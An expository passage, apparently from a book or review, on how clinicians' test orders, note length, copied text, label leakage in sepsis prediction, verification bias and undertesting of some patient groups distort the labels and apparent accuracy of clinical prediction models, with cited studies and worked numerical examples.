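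The amount of data in a patient's record can also indicate how sick the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Anaesthetists rate patients' health on a scale where class 1 means healthy and class 4 means having a severe disease that constantly threatens the patient's life. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as class 1 patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore get a training set of unusually sick patients. This problem is separate from that of patients for whom nobody ordered the relevant test.

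### Predictions from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a model could perform using data on what clinicians did, without what they found. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. A bill lists the tests, drugs and procedures a patient received, but no test results, vital signs or notes. If it includes a troponin test, for instance, somebody probably suspected a heart attack, but the bill doesn't show whether the test was positive.

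Their model received each patient's age, sex and other background details, some facts about the admission, and the charges from the first day. They compared its AUROC with published results from models that used full health records.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

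The model given the bill got 78% to 89% of the way from chance (0.5) to the full-record result, even though it received only the charges up to midnight. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., that was half an hour of data, while the full-record models had 24 hours.

Clinicians' actions don't necessarily supply 78% to 89% of a risk model's accuracy, because bills and medical findings overlap. A patient in shock has low blood pressure and also a bill for the drugs that raise it, so a model could get much the same information from either. Separating their contributions would require another model trained only on the measurements, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues didn't train one. Some charges were for routine care that required no particular suspicion, and age and type of admission are informative even without charges. The full-record results also came from different patients, at only two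 hospitals.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that a model should beat these scores before anyone claims it can guide clinicians' decisions about individual patients. This seems right, because a model that has laboratory values and vital signs but predicts no better than billing data may add nothing to what the staff already think.

The scores can't serve as a benchmark for diagnosis, though. Whether a patient has had a heart attack doesn't depend on what the doctor does next, but all three outcomes depend partly on later care, and a long stay is partly the hospital's decision.

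### Does a long note mean a sick patient?

There is little direct evidence that models learn to treat a long note as a sign of disease. They might, since a doctor with a complicated or worrying patient has more to explain. The evidence about test orders is much stronger. In that research, the same test result was compared at different times, and researchers then checked who survived. The large studies of note length mostly counted words and looked at who wrote the notes.

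Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which hospital patients were more likely to have a cardiac arrest if their nurses recorded vital signs more often. But this is about how often staff made an entry, which is closer to ordering a test than to writing a long note.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) gives the best description of what makes notes long. The study covers 2.7 million notes from office visits in 46 specialties at a medical centre in Oregon. The median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. A quarter of the 2009 notes had more than 660 words, so a typical 2018 note would almost have ranked among the longest quarter in 2009. Nothing suggests that the typical patient became that much sicker over those years.

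In 2018, clinicians typed only 29% of the text in an average note. Templates supplied 56%, and 15% was copied. Among notes that Rule and colleagues could compare with the same author's previous note on the same patient, the median share of repeated text rose from 48% in 2009 to 59% in 2018.

Doctors still in training wrote notes 26% longer than other clinicians, after accounting for factors such as the type of visit. Clinicians who had joined the centre more recently also wrote longer notes, by 1.8% for each later starting year. On these estimates, a trainee who joined in 2018 would write a note almost 60% longer than an established doctor who joined in 2005, for a similar visit.

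Notes grew by about 50% in primary care and 84% in adult specialties. Notes for visits at billing level 4 were 28% longer than those at level 3. The extra length could reflect sicker patients, billing rules, or both, because higher levels are meant for more complex visits, but the rules of the time also required more documentation to justify them. Rule and colleagues did not link note length to what happened to patients, so their data can't show how much each contributed.

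Differences between authors can be even larger in intensive care. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, examined 60,127 daily notes from one intensive care unit. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, wrote a median of 10,690 characters per note, compared with 1,922 for the attending physicians who supervised them. A model that treated length as a sign of severity could give very different estimates for the same patient depending on whose note it received. On days when residents had more notes to write, each note was also longer, with more template text and less typed text, so its length may have reflected the doctor's workload more than the patient's condition.

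Policy can affect note length too. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* compared cancer doctors' notes before and after patients gained access to them. Progress notes grew by about 500 characters, while notes from first visits didn't change significantly. Software that drafts notes now also influences their length.

The number of notes in patients' records has changed over time, as has their length. *Call me Dr Ishmael*, a study of 730,968 emergency visits, counted the earlier notes available to the doctor at each visit. The median rose from 5 in 2006 to 359 in 2022. Three-quarters of visits had 16 notes or fewer in 2006, while three-quarters had at least 84 in 2022. A model that had learned to associate 50 or more earlier notes with chronic illness would have applied that association to most emergency patients in 2022.

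Note length could still be linked to disease among notes by the same author, in the same year and for the same kind of visit. Comparing such notes would test for a link much better than comparing raw word counts, which reflect the patient's condition along with everything else that affects length.

### What happens when the copied text is gone

Copying can also repeat a suspicion throughout a record. If one doctor writes "possible sepsis" on Monday and colleagues copy the sentence until Thursday, the record mentions one doctor's suspicion four times, perhaps even after tests have ruled sepsis out. In a study by Grattan and colleagues, one reviewer compared the copied text in 173 residents' notes with test results, drug records and other sources, and found at least one error in 149 of them (86%). One note still described a patient as improving and about to come off a heart drug, although the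 patient had got worse and doctors had restarted the drug. Nearly half of the notes contained text copied from another author.

In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built TRACE, a program that removes template text and repeated passages from clinical notes. It uses the record system's logs to find the templates and earlier notes an author drew on, matches them against the finished note, and then looks for other recurring passages. TRACE deletes template text but keeps the first copy of any passage repeated within one patient's record. In the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, it removed 47.3% of all text.

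To see whether the loss mattered, Cahoon and colleagues trained prediction models on original and shortened notes from other groups of patients, whose notes TRACE had shortened by 12% to 31%. The AUROC for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth was 0.747 with the original notes and 0.751 with the shortened ones. For readmission within 30 days, it went from 0.802 to 0.803 at Stanford and from 0.712 to 0.708 at a Boston hospital. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

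So the removed text contributed little to these predictions and doesn't seem to have harmed them much either. A 2022 paper by Liu, Capurro and colleagues, *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, appears consistent with this. Cahoon and colleagues summarise it as showing that removing duplicates doesn't worsen predictions and may improve them in some settings. That is weaker than the claim that bloated notes generally degrade prediction models.

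The TRACE results don't show whether models use the length of notes. The prediction models received only the most recent 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each patient, so all records over that limit gave them inputs of the same length. Shortening the notes also made room for older ones within that limit. If TRACE shortened everybody's notes by a similar proportion, the patients with the longest notes would still have had the longest notes.

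Template text can be informative. A stroke assessment form shows that somebody considered a stroke, even if all its wording is standard. Cahoon and colleagues suggest that removing templates may help models work at other hospitals, where the forms differ, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Sepsis and the orders that come first

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want software that warns them before it develops. Sepsis prediction illustrates *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs include information that exists only because somebody had already suspected or made the diagnosis.

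In sepsis prediction, the leak occurs because doctors can start treatment before the time recorded as the onset of sepsis. Suppose a doctor becomes concerned at 10:00, orders a blood culture (a laboratory test for bacteria), and starts antibiotics. At 11:00 the patient's measurements meet the formal criteria for sepsis, and researchers label that time as the onset. A model that raises the alarm at 10:30 appears to have predicted sepsis half an hour in advance, but it may have raised the alarm because the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

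*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this mattered for a model from Epic, a large American supplier of health record systems. The model calculated a score from the record every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. The data covered 77,582 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 (4.9%) of which involved sepsis.

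Kamran and colleagues looked for orders that suggest a clinician suspects sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point, and a quarter of antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before it. The researchers then scored the same model three times, excluding more of the later predictions each time.

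| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before anyone had acted on a suspicion, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of its alerts were correct, roughly the same as if the hospital had chosen patients at random.

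The AUROC fell most, from 0.62 to 0.53, when the researchers excluded predictions made after a blood culture order. Excluding those made after an order for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors often order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the model may have been picking up their suspicion. But excluding predictions after a fluid order was somewhat less likely to lower the AUROC, since fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had such an order, and it usually came at about the time they met the sepsis criteria.

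Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Moving the cut-off earlier also leaves a model with less information, and with patients who may not look ill yet. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, background details and past visits, but no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. More than half of the Epic model's drop may therefore have come from predicting earlier rather than from losing the doctors' orders.

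The scoring method may also have played a part. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours. If the scores of patients without sepsis ran until discharge, those patients had far more chances to get a high score by accident, which would lower the AUROC and could even push it below 0.5. Lichtner, who works on sepsis prediction in intensive care, distinguishes this "peak score" method from a single prediction at a fixed time before onset and from continuous evaluation, and the choice of method can change a model's measured performance.

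Even so, 0.87 is the wrong number for a hospital that wants an early warning. The 0.62 is also too high, although such models had usually been tested by counting predictions only up to the time the patient met the sepsis criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* gives another reason to doubt that cut-off. In that study, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of the condition. Doctors may act later on a busy ward than they would on a written case. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a model that predicts Sepsis-3 four hours ahead may be flagging patients whom doctors would already be treating.

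Notes can leak in the same way, because the date on a note isn't always the date it was finished. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* reports that in MIMIC-III, a widely used public collection of hospital records, staff completed about 5% of clearly identified admission notes after the event researchers were trying to predict, in this case the patient's death. A developer who assumes that an admission note contains only what staff knew on admission will give the model some information from the future.

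### When a clinician's suspicion is useful

A doctor who orders a test at 3 a.m. has usually looked at the patient, noticed things that aren't in the record, and drawn on years of experience. Agniel and colleagues argue that the order reflects some of this, and that analysts who treat it as noise lose valuable information. Analysts who only want to estimate how sick patients are have little reason to ignore what their doctors thought.

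Insurers and researchers often have records of which tests were done but not of the results. Agniel and colleagues suggest using short gaps between repeat tests to identify results that were probably abnormal. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that hospitals use predictions based on clinicians' actions to plan staffing. These predictions can help a manager who needs to know how many very sick patients are in the hospital, even if the doctors already know.

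Another use is risk adjustment, or accounting for how sick patients were before comparing outcomes such as two hospitals' death rates. A clinician's suspicion can help with this too, but only if the hospitals order tests for similar reasons. If one hospital tests similar patients more often, its patients will look sicker than they are, and its adjusted death rate will look better than it should.

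The doctor who ordered a test learns very little from the fact that it was ordered, just as the dermatologist learns little from the ruler. Let Y be the disease, S everything the doctor knows and suspects, and R the order. If the doctor placed the order only because of S, then P(Y | S, R) = P(Y | S), so the order adds nothing to what the doctor already knew. It may still help someone who doesn't share that knowledge, such as a colleague taking over at the end of a shift.

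A test order can also be misleading. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model trained on orders may still rate the patient as high-risk because of the original order. The clinician may then order more tests to find out why, and those orders could raise the risk estimate further.

A change in ordering habits can make a model's predictions less accurate across a whole hospital. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order a lactate test for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900. A model whose only input is whether a patient had the test will estimate the risk at 47% for those who did and 2% for those who didn't. Its AUROC is 0.85, without using any lactate values. The hospital then tells staff to order the test for anyone with a fever, and they now order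 it for 95 of the patients with sepsis and 450 of the others. The patients are no sicker than before, but the model predicts about 267 cases of sepsis instead of 100, and its AUROC falls to about 0.73.

Such changes are realistic. Kamran and colleagues note that a national quality measure in the United States encourages hospitals to start sepsis treatment early. This gives clinicians a reason to order tests and antibiotics on weaker suspicion, and each order then becomes weaker evidence of sepsis.

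Developers can use a separate model for information about doctors' actions, so that it isn't presented as a second opinion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine one model that estimates risk from what the doctor does after a scan for blood clots in the lungs, and another that uses only the scan. If the first model gives a low risk and the second a high one, either the doctor has missed a clot or the software has misread the image, and someone should look at the scan again.

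## Patients who were never tested and are recorded as healthy

Test orders can give a model information about what doctors suspect, as they did in sepsis prediction. Tests that doctors don't order also affect the labels, because an untested patient can't get a positive result and many developers label such patients as healthy. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests encountered a version of this problem long before anyone trained models on hospital records.

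### A biopsy for some men only

*Verification bias* is the distortion that arises when only some patients receive the test that would confirm or exclude a disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein drew attention to it in 1978, and Begg and Greenes published a method to correct for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the reference standard, only if a man's PSA is above a cut-off such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Researchers therefore know little about how many men below the cut-off have cancer.

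Suppose 1,000 men have the blood test and 100 of them have cancer. PSA is high in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the 900 without cancer. All 240 men with a high PSA have a biopsy. Of the 760 men with a low PSA, 76 are randomly chosen for a biopsy, and four of them have cancer. The remaining 684 men have no biopsy, and the apparent accuracy of the blood test depends on how researchers handle them in the analysis.

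| Treatment of the 684 men without a biopsy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Use their true disease state | 60% | 80% |
| Leave them out | 94% | 29% |
| Count them as healthy | 94% | 81% |

Leaving these men out removes most of the cancers that the blood test missed, so its sensitivity looks far too high. It also removes most of the healthy men with a low PSA, so its specificity looks far too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes errors in the same directions for scans. Counting the men as healthy nearly corrects the specificity, but the sensitivity is still wrong, and 36 men with cancer are now recorded as healthy.

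*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes Begg and Greenes's method, which uses the men who had a biopsy to estimate how many of the others have cancer. Four (5.3%) of the 76 biopsied men with a low PSA had cancer. At that rate, 36 of the other 684 men with a low PSA would also have cancer, and including them returns the estimated sensitivity to 60%.

This works only if men with the same PSA result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. If doctors had chosen the 76 men because of other warning signs and found 12 cancers instead of four, the method would give an estimate of 120 missed cancers instead of 40, and a sensitivity of 33%. Even if the men were chosen at random, such small numbers would make the estimate unreliable. Finding two cancers would give a sensitivity of 75%, and finding six would give 50%. The PSA paper tested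 such corrections in simulations and found them inadequate when there are few false negatives (patients with the disease whom the test missed).

Researchers can't always give every patient the reference standard, because it may be invasive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no sign of a clot during follow-up. If the substitute is less reliable than the main reference standard, both sensitivity and specificity can look better than they are.

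Verification bias was common in older research on diagnostic tests. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

### How a missing test becomes a negative label

Machine-learning developers often give untested patients a negative label, as in the third row of the table. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that reviewing every chart in a large database costs too much, so developers take labels from test results instead. Leaving untested patients out could produce a model that applies only to the few whom doctors test. Sometimes the definition of the disease makes untested patients negative. Many definitions of sepsis, for example, require laboratory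 results, so a patient without them can't count as having it.

In the PSA example, the error affects the assessment of an existing test, but in machine learning the model also learns from the error. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a disease. Doctors test 90% of the first group, who have typical symptoms, and 30% of the second, who have atypical symptoms. The test is perfect, and within each group doctors are equally likely to test people with and without the disease.

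The hospital finds 90 cases in the typical group and 30 in the atypical group, so the labels put the disease rates at 9% and 3%. A model that fits these labels perfectly will rate typical patients as three times as risky, although 10% of both groups are ill. For patients with inputs X, the probability of a positive label is

P(positive label | X) = P(disease | X) × P(test | disease, X).

The share of patients recorded as having the disease is 10% × 90% = 9% in the typical group and 10% × 30% = 3% in the atypical group. The model learns these products, and no one can tell from the labels alone how much of each comes from the disease and how much from the testing.

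An ordinary evaluation would not reveal the mistake either. If the model can use only the type of symptoms a patient has, its AUROC is 0.63 against the labels but 0.5 against patients' actual disease state. If the hospital then tests only patients with an estimated risk above 5%, it will test everyone in the typical group and nobody in the atypical group, which will make later labels even worse.

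If the inputs don't distinguish the groups, perhaps because nobody recorded the symptoms, the model can only learn the average. There are 120 positive labels among 2,000 patients, so it gives everyone a risk of 6%. This removes the gap in predicted risk between the groups, but the model now understates everyone's risk, because doctors still missed 70 cases in the atypical group and 10 in the other.

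A developer who kept only the tested patients would get the right answer in this example, because 90 of 900 and 30 of 300 are both 10%. But this works only if doctors test people regardless of whether they have the disease, which is unrealistic. Suppose they still tested 300 atypical patients but chose them well enough to find 60 of the 100 cases. The estimated rate would be 20% among tested patients and 6% if the whole group were included and untested patients were labeled negative. The true rate, 10%, is between the two. If the test is perfect, the lower estimate can't be above the true rate, and the higher one can't be below it as long as tested patients are at least as likely to be ill as untested ones.

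### Why sinusitis predicts stroke

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's stroke model may show the same problem in real records. It applied logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a coefficient, to the diagnoses patients had received in the previous year. Sinusitis, an accidental injury and colon cancer screening appeared to predict stroke about as strongly as heart disease did.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer explain that a stroke is recorded only if the patient has symptoms, seeks care for them and gets tested. This "measured" stroke therefore reflects people's use of health care as well as their biology. The predictors are also measured imperfectly, since sinusitis is recorded only if somebody sees a doctor about it.

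Differences in how often people see doctors can make two conditions look linked when they have no biological connection. Suppose that 5,000 people see doctors often and 5,000 rarely do, and that 100 people in each group have a stroke. Doctors record 80 of the strokes among the frequent visitors and 20 among the others. Sinusitis is on file for 30% of the frequent visitors and 5% of the others. The 1,750 people with recorded sinusitis will have about 25 recorded strokes, or 1.4%, and the other 8,250 will have about 75, or 0.9%. Sinusitis appears to raise the risk of stroke by more than half, though the true rate is 2% with or without it.

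Biology might explain some of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results. An accident can cause a stroke by tearing an artery in the neck. It's much harder to see how colon cancer screening could cause one. If anything, people who get screened should be healthier than average, just as the routine check-up tests at the two Boston hospitals were associated with better survival. Use of health care could account for all of these predictors, although the list alone can't prove it.

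Death is a useful comparison because hospitals and registries can record it whether or not anyone ordered a brain scan. In the example, if strokes are equally deadly in both groups and treatment makes no difference, sinusitis won't predict death within 30 days, even though it predicts a recorded stroke. A real biological cause of strokes should predict both death and recorded strokes. The comparison is imperfect because frequent visitors may have other illnesses and a diagnosis can save a patient's life.

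The order of the coefficients matters less than the overall pattern. A coefficient's standard error measures how much it would typically vary by chance, and it can be large for an uncommon diagnosis. With only 25 recorded strokes among people with sinusitis, chance would typically move the count up or down by about five, so the 1.4% could easily have been 1.1% or 1.7%. A small difference between the coefficients for sinusitis and heart disease would therefore be weak evidence of which is the better predictor.

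Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models can magnify errors in human judgment as well as reproduce them. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to examine for stroke could give more attention to people who already see doctors often and less to those whose strokes go unrecorded.

### When undertesting affects the ranking

Chang and colleagues worked out when missing tests make a model perform differently for two groups. They use five variables. A is the patient's group, which could be race, sex or hospital, and X is the patient's measurements and other inputs. T is whether the patient had the test, and Y is whether the patient has the disease. Ỹ is the label, which equals Y if the patient had the test and is negative otherwise. They first assume the test is perfect, then extend the argument to imperfect tests by treating a false negative like a missing test.

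*Disparate censorship* means that the overall testing rates differ, P₀(T) ≠ P₁(T), where the subscripts stand for the two groups. "Censorship" is the statistician's word for an outcome that nobody observed. *Undertesting* means testing one group less often than another at the same level of risk, r. Formally, group 1 is undertested if

∫ max(0, P₀(T | r) − P₁(T | r)) dr > 0.

Hospitals that test old people for stroke more often than young people produce disparate censorship, but they do not undertest the young if they test people at equal risk at the same rate. Undertesting can also occur when two groups have the same overall testing rate, for example when one group is sicker and doctors otherwise test more as risk rises. The formula for undertesting counts only the gaps that disadvantage the group being assessed, so two groups can each be undertested relative to the other, at different levels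 of risk.

Chang and colleagues compare the AUROC within each group. They also use a cross-group version, the probability that a random ill patient from one group gets a higher score than a random healthy patient from the other. In the example with typical and atypical symptoms, everyone within a group has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 in both groups and there is no gap. But patients with typical symptoms all score higher than patients with atypical symptoms, so the cross-group AUROC is 1 when the ill patient has typical symptoms and 0 when the ill patient has atypical ones. The cross-group gap is therefore 1, the largest possible.

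Chang and colleagues consider three settings:

- **The groups have the same inputs and the same risk for any given inputs.** The model can't distinguish the groups, so no performance gap arises, even with undertesting. This is how both groups got an estimate of 6%. It also shows that a model without a gap can still be wrong about everyone, because both measures concern ranking and ignore calibration.
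- **The inputs differ, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk.** One group might have more people with high blood pressure, for example. Here the gap disappears, given enough data, if doctors miss no cases or if the lower-risk group is the undertested one.
- **The inputs are distributed alike, but the same inputs imply different risks.** Chang and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, whose symptoms may differ between women and men. The gap disappears if, within each group, doctors weigh the symptoms in the same proportions as the disease does and differ only in how much risk they require before testing. The model must also receive the patient's group as an input.

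In the second setting, the model can rank patients wrongly if doctors undertest the high-risk group. Suppose that everyone with a risk score above 5 has the disease, and that doctors test the low-risk group from 5 but the high-risk group only from 7. An ill patient with a score of 6 then gets a positive label in the low-risk group and a negative one in the high-risk group. As scores rise from 5 to 7, more of the patients come from the high-risk group, so the share with positive labels can fall. The model then learns to rank some sicker patients below healthier ones. If doctors undertest the low-risk group instead, the share with positive labels rises with the scores, and the ranking stays correct.

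Chang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 2,000 training patients, ten measurements per patient and the same disease cut-off of 5. Doctors tested everyone above their group's threshold and 5% of the rest. The researchers trained models on the resulting labels, judged them by the true disease state of 20,000 new patients, and repeated this 100 times. In each result below, the other group's threshold stayed at 5, so doctors missed none of its sick patients.

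| Testing threshold for the undertested group | High-risk group undertested: AUROC gap | Cross-group gap | Low-risk group undertested: AUROC gap | Cross-group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| 5.8 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.044 |
| 6.6 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| 7.0 | 0.050 | 0.166 | 0.010 | 0.057 |

As expected, undertesting the high-risk group did much more damage than undertesting the other group, but mild undertesting had little effect on either. Doctors missed no patients in the top row, so the small gaps there come from limited training data.

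Undertesting one group can also worsen the model's performance for a group that doctors test properly. At a threshold of 7.0 for the high-risk group, its AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.900, while the low-risk group's fell further, from 0.983 to 0.850. This is probably because the model applies what it learned from both groups to everyone. Most people with the disease in the low-risk group have scores not far above 5, where the high-risk group's missed cases distort the model's predictions most.

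In the third setting, Chang and colleagues changed how the measurements related to the disease in one group, while doctors kept deciding whom to test by the other group's pattern. With the largest change to four of the ten measurements, the AUROC gap reached 0.134, even though doctors used the same threshold of 5 for both groups. Raising the threshold to 7 for the group with the altered pattern widened the gap to 0.266.

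Even when the pattern did not change, a threshold of 7 for one group produced a gap of 0.143. In theory, there should be no gap here given enough data, but the model had very few positive labels from which to learn about patients below the threshold. So a modest dataset in which doctors rarely test some kinds of patient may produce a gap even if it meets the mathematical condition for a zero gap.

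The theory also requires that the inputs perfectly determine who has the disease and that doctors follow a strict cut-off, except for the few patients they test at random. Neither is true of a busy emergency department, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how closely real hospitals match their assumptions. Their results show how undertesting can distort a model, but can't be used to predict how much it will do so at a particular hospital.

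### Who gets fewer tests

Chang and colleagues then looked for differences in testing in MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III with records from a Boston hospital. They calculated what share of 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients included each of nine common tests. Black patients had significantly lower rates for seven. For example, 63.7% of their admissions included a basic metabolic panel, a routine set of blood measurements, compared with 71.3% for white patients. The rates were 13.0% and 15.2% for blood cultures, and 26.6% and 27.6% for chest X-rays. The differences for troponin and for D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule out clots, were small enough to be due to chance.

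These figures show disparate censorship but, as Chang and colleagues say, don't prove undertesting. The comparison didn't account for patients' age, reason for admission or severity of illness. A shorter stay also gives doctors less time to order a test. The statistical test treated every admission as independent, although some patients were admitted repeatedly, so the results are probably less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

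The gap in blood cultures could still affect the labels if a developer's definition of sepsis requires a blood culture. If both groups had sepsis equally often and the gap were the same for patients with and without sepsis, Black patients would be labeled as having sepsis 14% less often.

Research on missed strokes comes closer to measuring undertesting, because later hospital admissions can reveal them. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024), a draft paper on Florida, reports that doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. The paper compares doctors' decisions with a machine-learning model's estimates of stroke risk, and attributes about 65% of the testing gap to doctors treating patients differently by race. That conclusion depends on the model's estimates being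 equally accurate for both groups, which is hard to guarantee if some strokes are never diagnosed.

Newman-Toker and colleagues found a smaller difference in their nine states. The odds of a probable missed stroke were 18% higher for Black patients than for non-Hispanic white patients, and 30% higher for Hispanic patients. These figures are adjusted for other characteristics such as age and insurance, which may be one reason they differ from the Florida result.

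Age made a much larger difference. Among patients admitted with a stroke, 3.98% of those aged 18 to 44 had a probable missed stroke in the previous 30 days, compared with 0.59% of those aged 75 and over. Men had 25% lower odds of a probable missed stroke than women. Privately insured patients had the highest odds and income made no difference, so poor access to care can't be the whole explanation. Each additional illness on a patient's record lowered the odds by 7%, perhaps because doctors take symptoms more seriously in people who are already ill.

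### Leaving low-risk patients untested

Doctors have good reasons not to test everybody. Tests cost money, some carry risks, and a positive result in someone very unlikely to be ill is often a false alarm. If doctors skip a test because the patient almost certainly doesn't have the disease, a negative label is almost certainly correct. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that undertesting raises fewer concerns if the untested patients don't have the condition.

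Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and doctors test 200 patients and find 95 of the cases. The labeling errors are harmless for most purposes, because only 5 of the 800 untested patients, or 0.6%, are wrongly labeled healthy, and the disease rate calculated from the labels is 9.5% instead of 10%.

It may still harm some patients, though. If all five missed cases are among 50 untested young patients with dizziness, the labels imply that this group has no risk, when its true risk is 10%, the same as everyone else's. The age figures for missed strokes suggest that this is a realistic worry. Strokes are rare in young people, so testing fewer of them makes sense, but the young people who do have strokes are more likely to have them missed.

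Recording untested patients as healthy does little harm if doctors find nearly all the cases among every kind of patient the model can distinguish. If they find a smaller share that is the same for every kind of patient, say 60%, the model underestimates every risk by the same factor but still ranks patients correctly. A developer who knows that share can correct the estimates by dividing them by it.

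When doctors find a larger share of cases among high-risk patients, the labels still rank patients correctly but exaggerate the differences in risk between them. Suppose one patient has a true risk of 20% and another 5%, and that doctors find 90% of cases among patients like the first and 40% among patients like the second. The labels then imply risks of 18% and 2%, so a fourfold difference becomes ninefold. This may not matter to a hospital that only needs to choose its ten sickest patients, but it matters much more to one that uses the 2% estimate to send the second patient home.

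Developers can't tell from the records that supplied the labels whether untested patients were healthy. If doctors almost never test young people with dizziness, the records will show few strokes among them, which seems to confirm that they don't need tests. Checking requires information that doesn't depend on the doctor's decision about whether to test, such as tests on a random sample of patients or data on later admissions and deaths. Researchers have used later admissions and deaths to look for missed heart attacks among untested patients.

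## Wrong test results and disagreeing experts in the labels

Even if a hospital tested everyone, some labels would be wrong. A scan can miss the disease, a specialist can misjudge a scan or slide, and software can misread the specialist's report. A billing code may reflect payment rules more than the patient's condition.

### Strokes that the scan misses

Suppose 1,000 dizzy patients all have a diffusion-weighted MRI, and 50 of them have had a stroke. If the scan detects 80% of the strokes and raises no false alarms, 40 of the 50 get a positive label and the other ten get a negative label, like the 950 patients without a stroke. With CT, which is much less sensitive, only about 4 to 14 of the 50 would get a positive label.

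MRI misses small strokes more often than large ones. If 15 of the 50 strokes are 10 millimetres across or smaller, MRI might miss eight of them and two of the other 35. It would still detect 80% overall, but the labels would include 94% of the larger strokes and fewer than half of the small ones. This is a *systematic label error*, which is more likely for some kinds of patient than for others. A *random label error* is equally likely for all patients with the same disease state. The type of error largely determines whether a model repeats the mistakes or averages them out.

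Missed strokes also make a good model look worse than it is. If a model flagged all 50 strokes and nobody else, a developer who judged it by the MRI results would count ten of them as false alarms.

### Pathologists reading the same slide

The reference standard for a suspicious mole is a biopsy. A pathologist examines a thin slice of the mole under a microscope and decides on the diagnosis. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) measured how much those diagnoses vary.

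They recruited 187 pathologists in ten US states and divided 240 biopsies into five sets of 48. Each pathologist read one set, so 36 to 39 people examined the same glass slide of each lesion. At least eight months later, 118 of them reread all or most of their slides without knowing they were the same cases. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into five classes and compared them with the consensus of three experienced skin pathologists.

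| Class | Agreed with own earlier reading | Agreed with another pathologist | Agreed with the expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: harmless or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma still confined to the skin's top layer | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

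The first two columns of percentages group lesions by a pathologist's own diagnosis, and the last groups them by the panel's. In all three columns, agreement is much higher at the extremes than in the middle. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different diagnostic terms.

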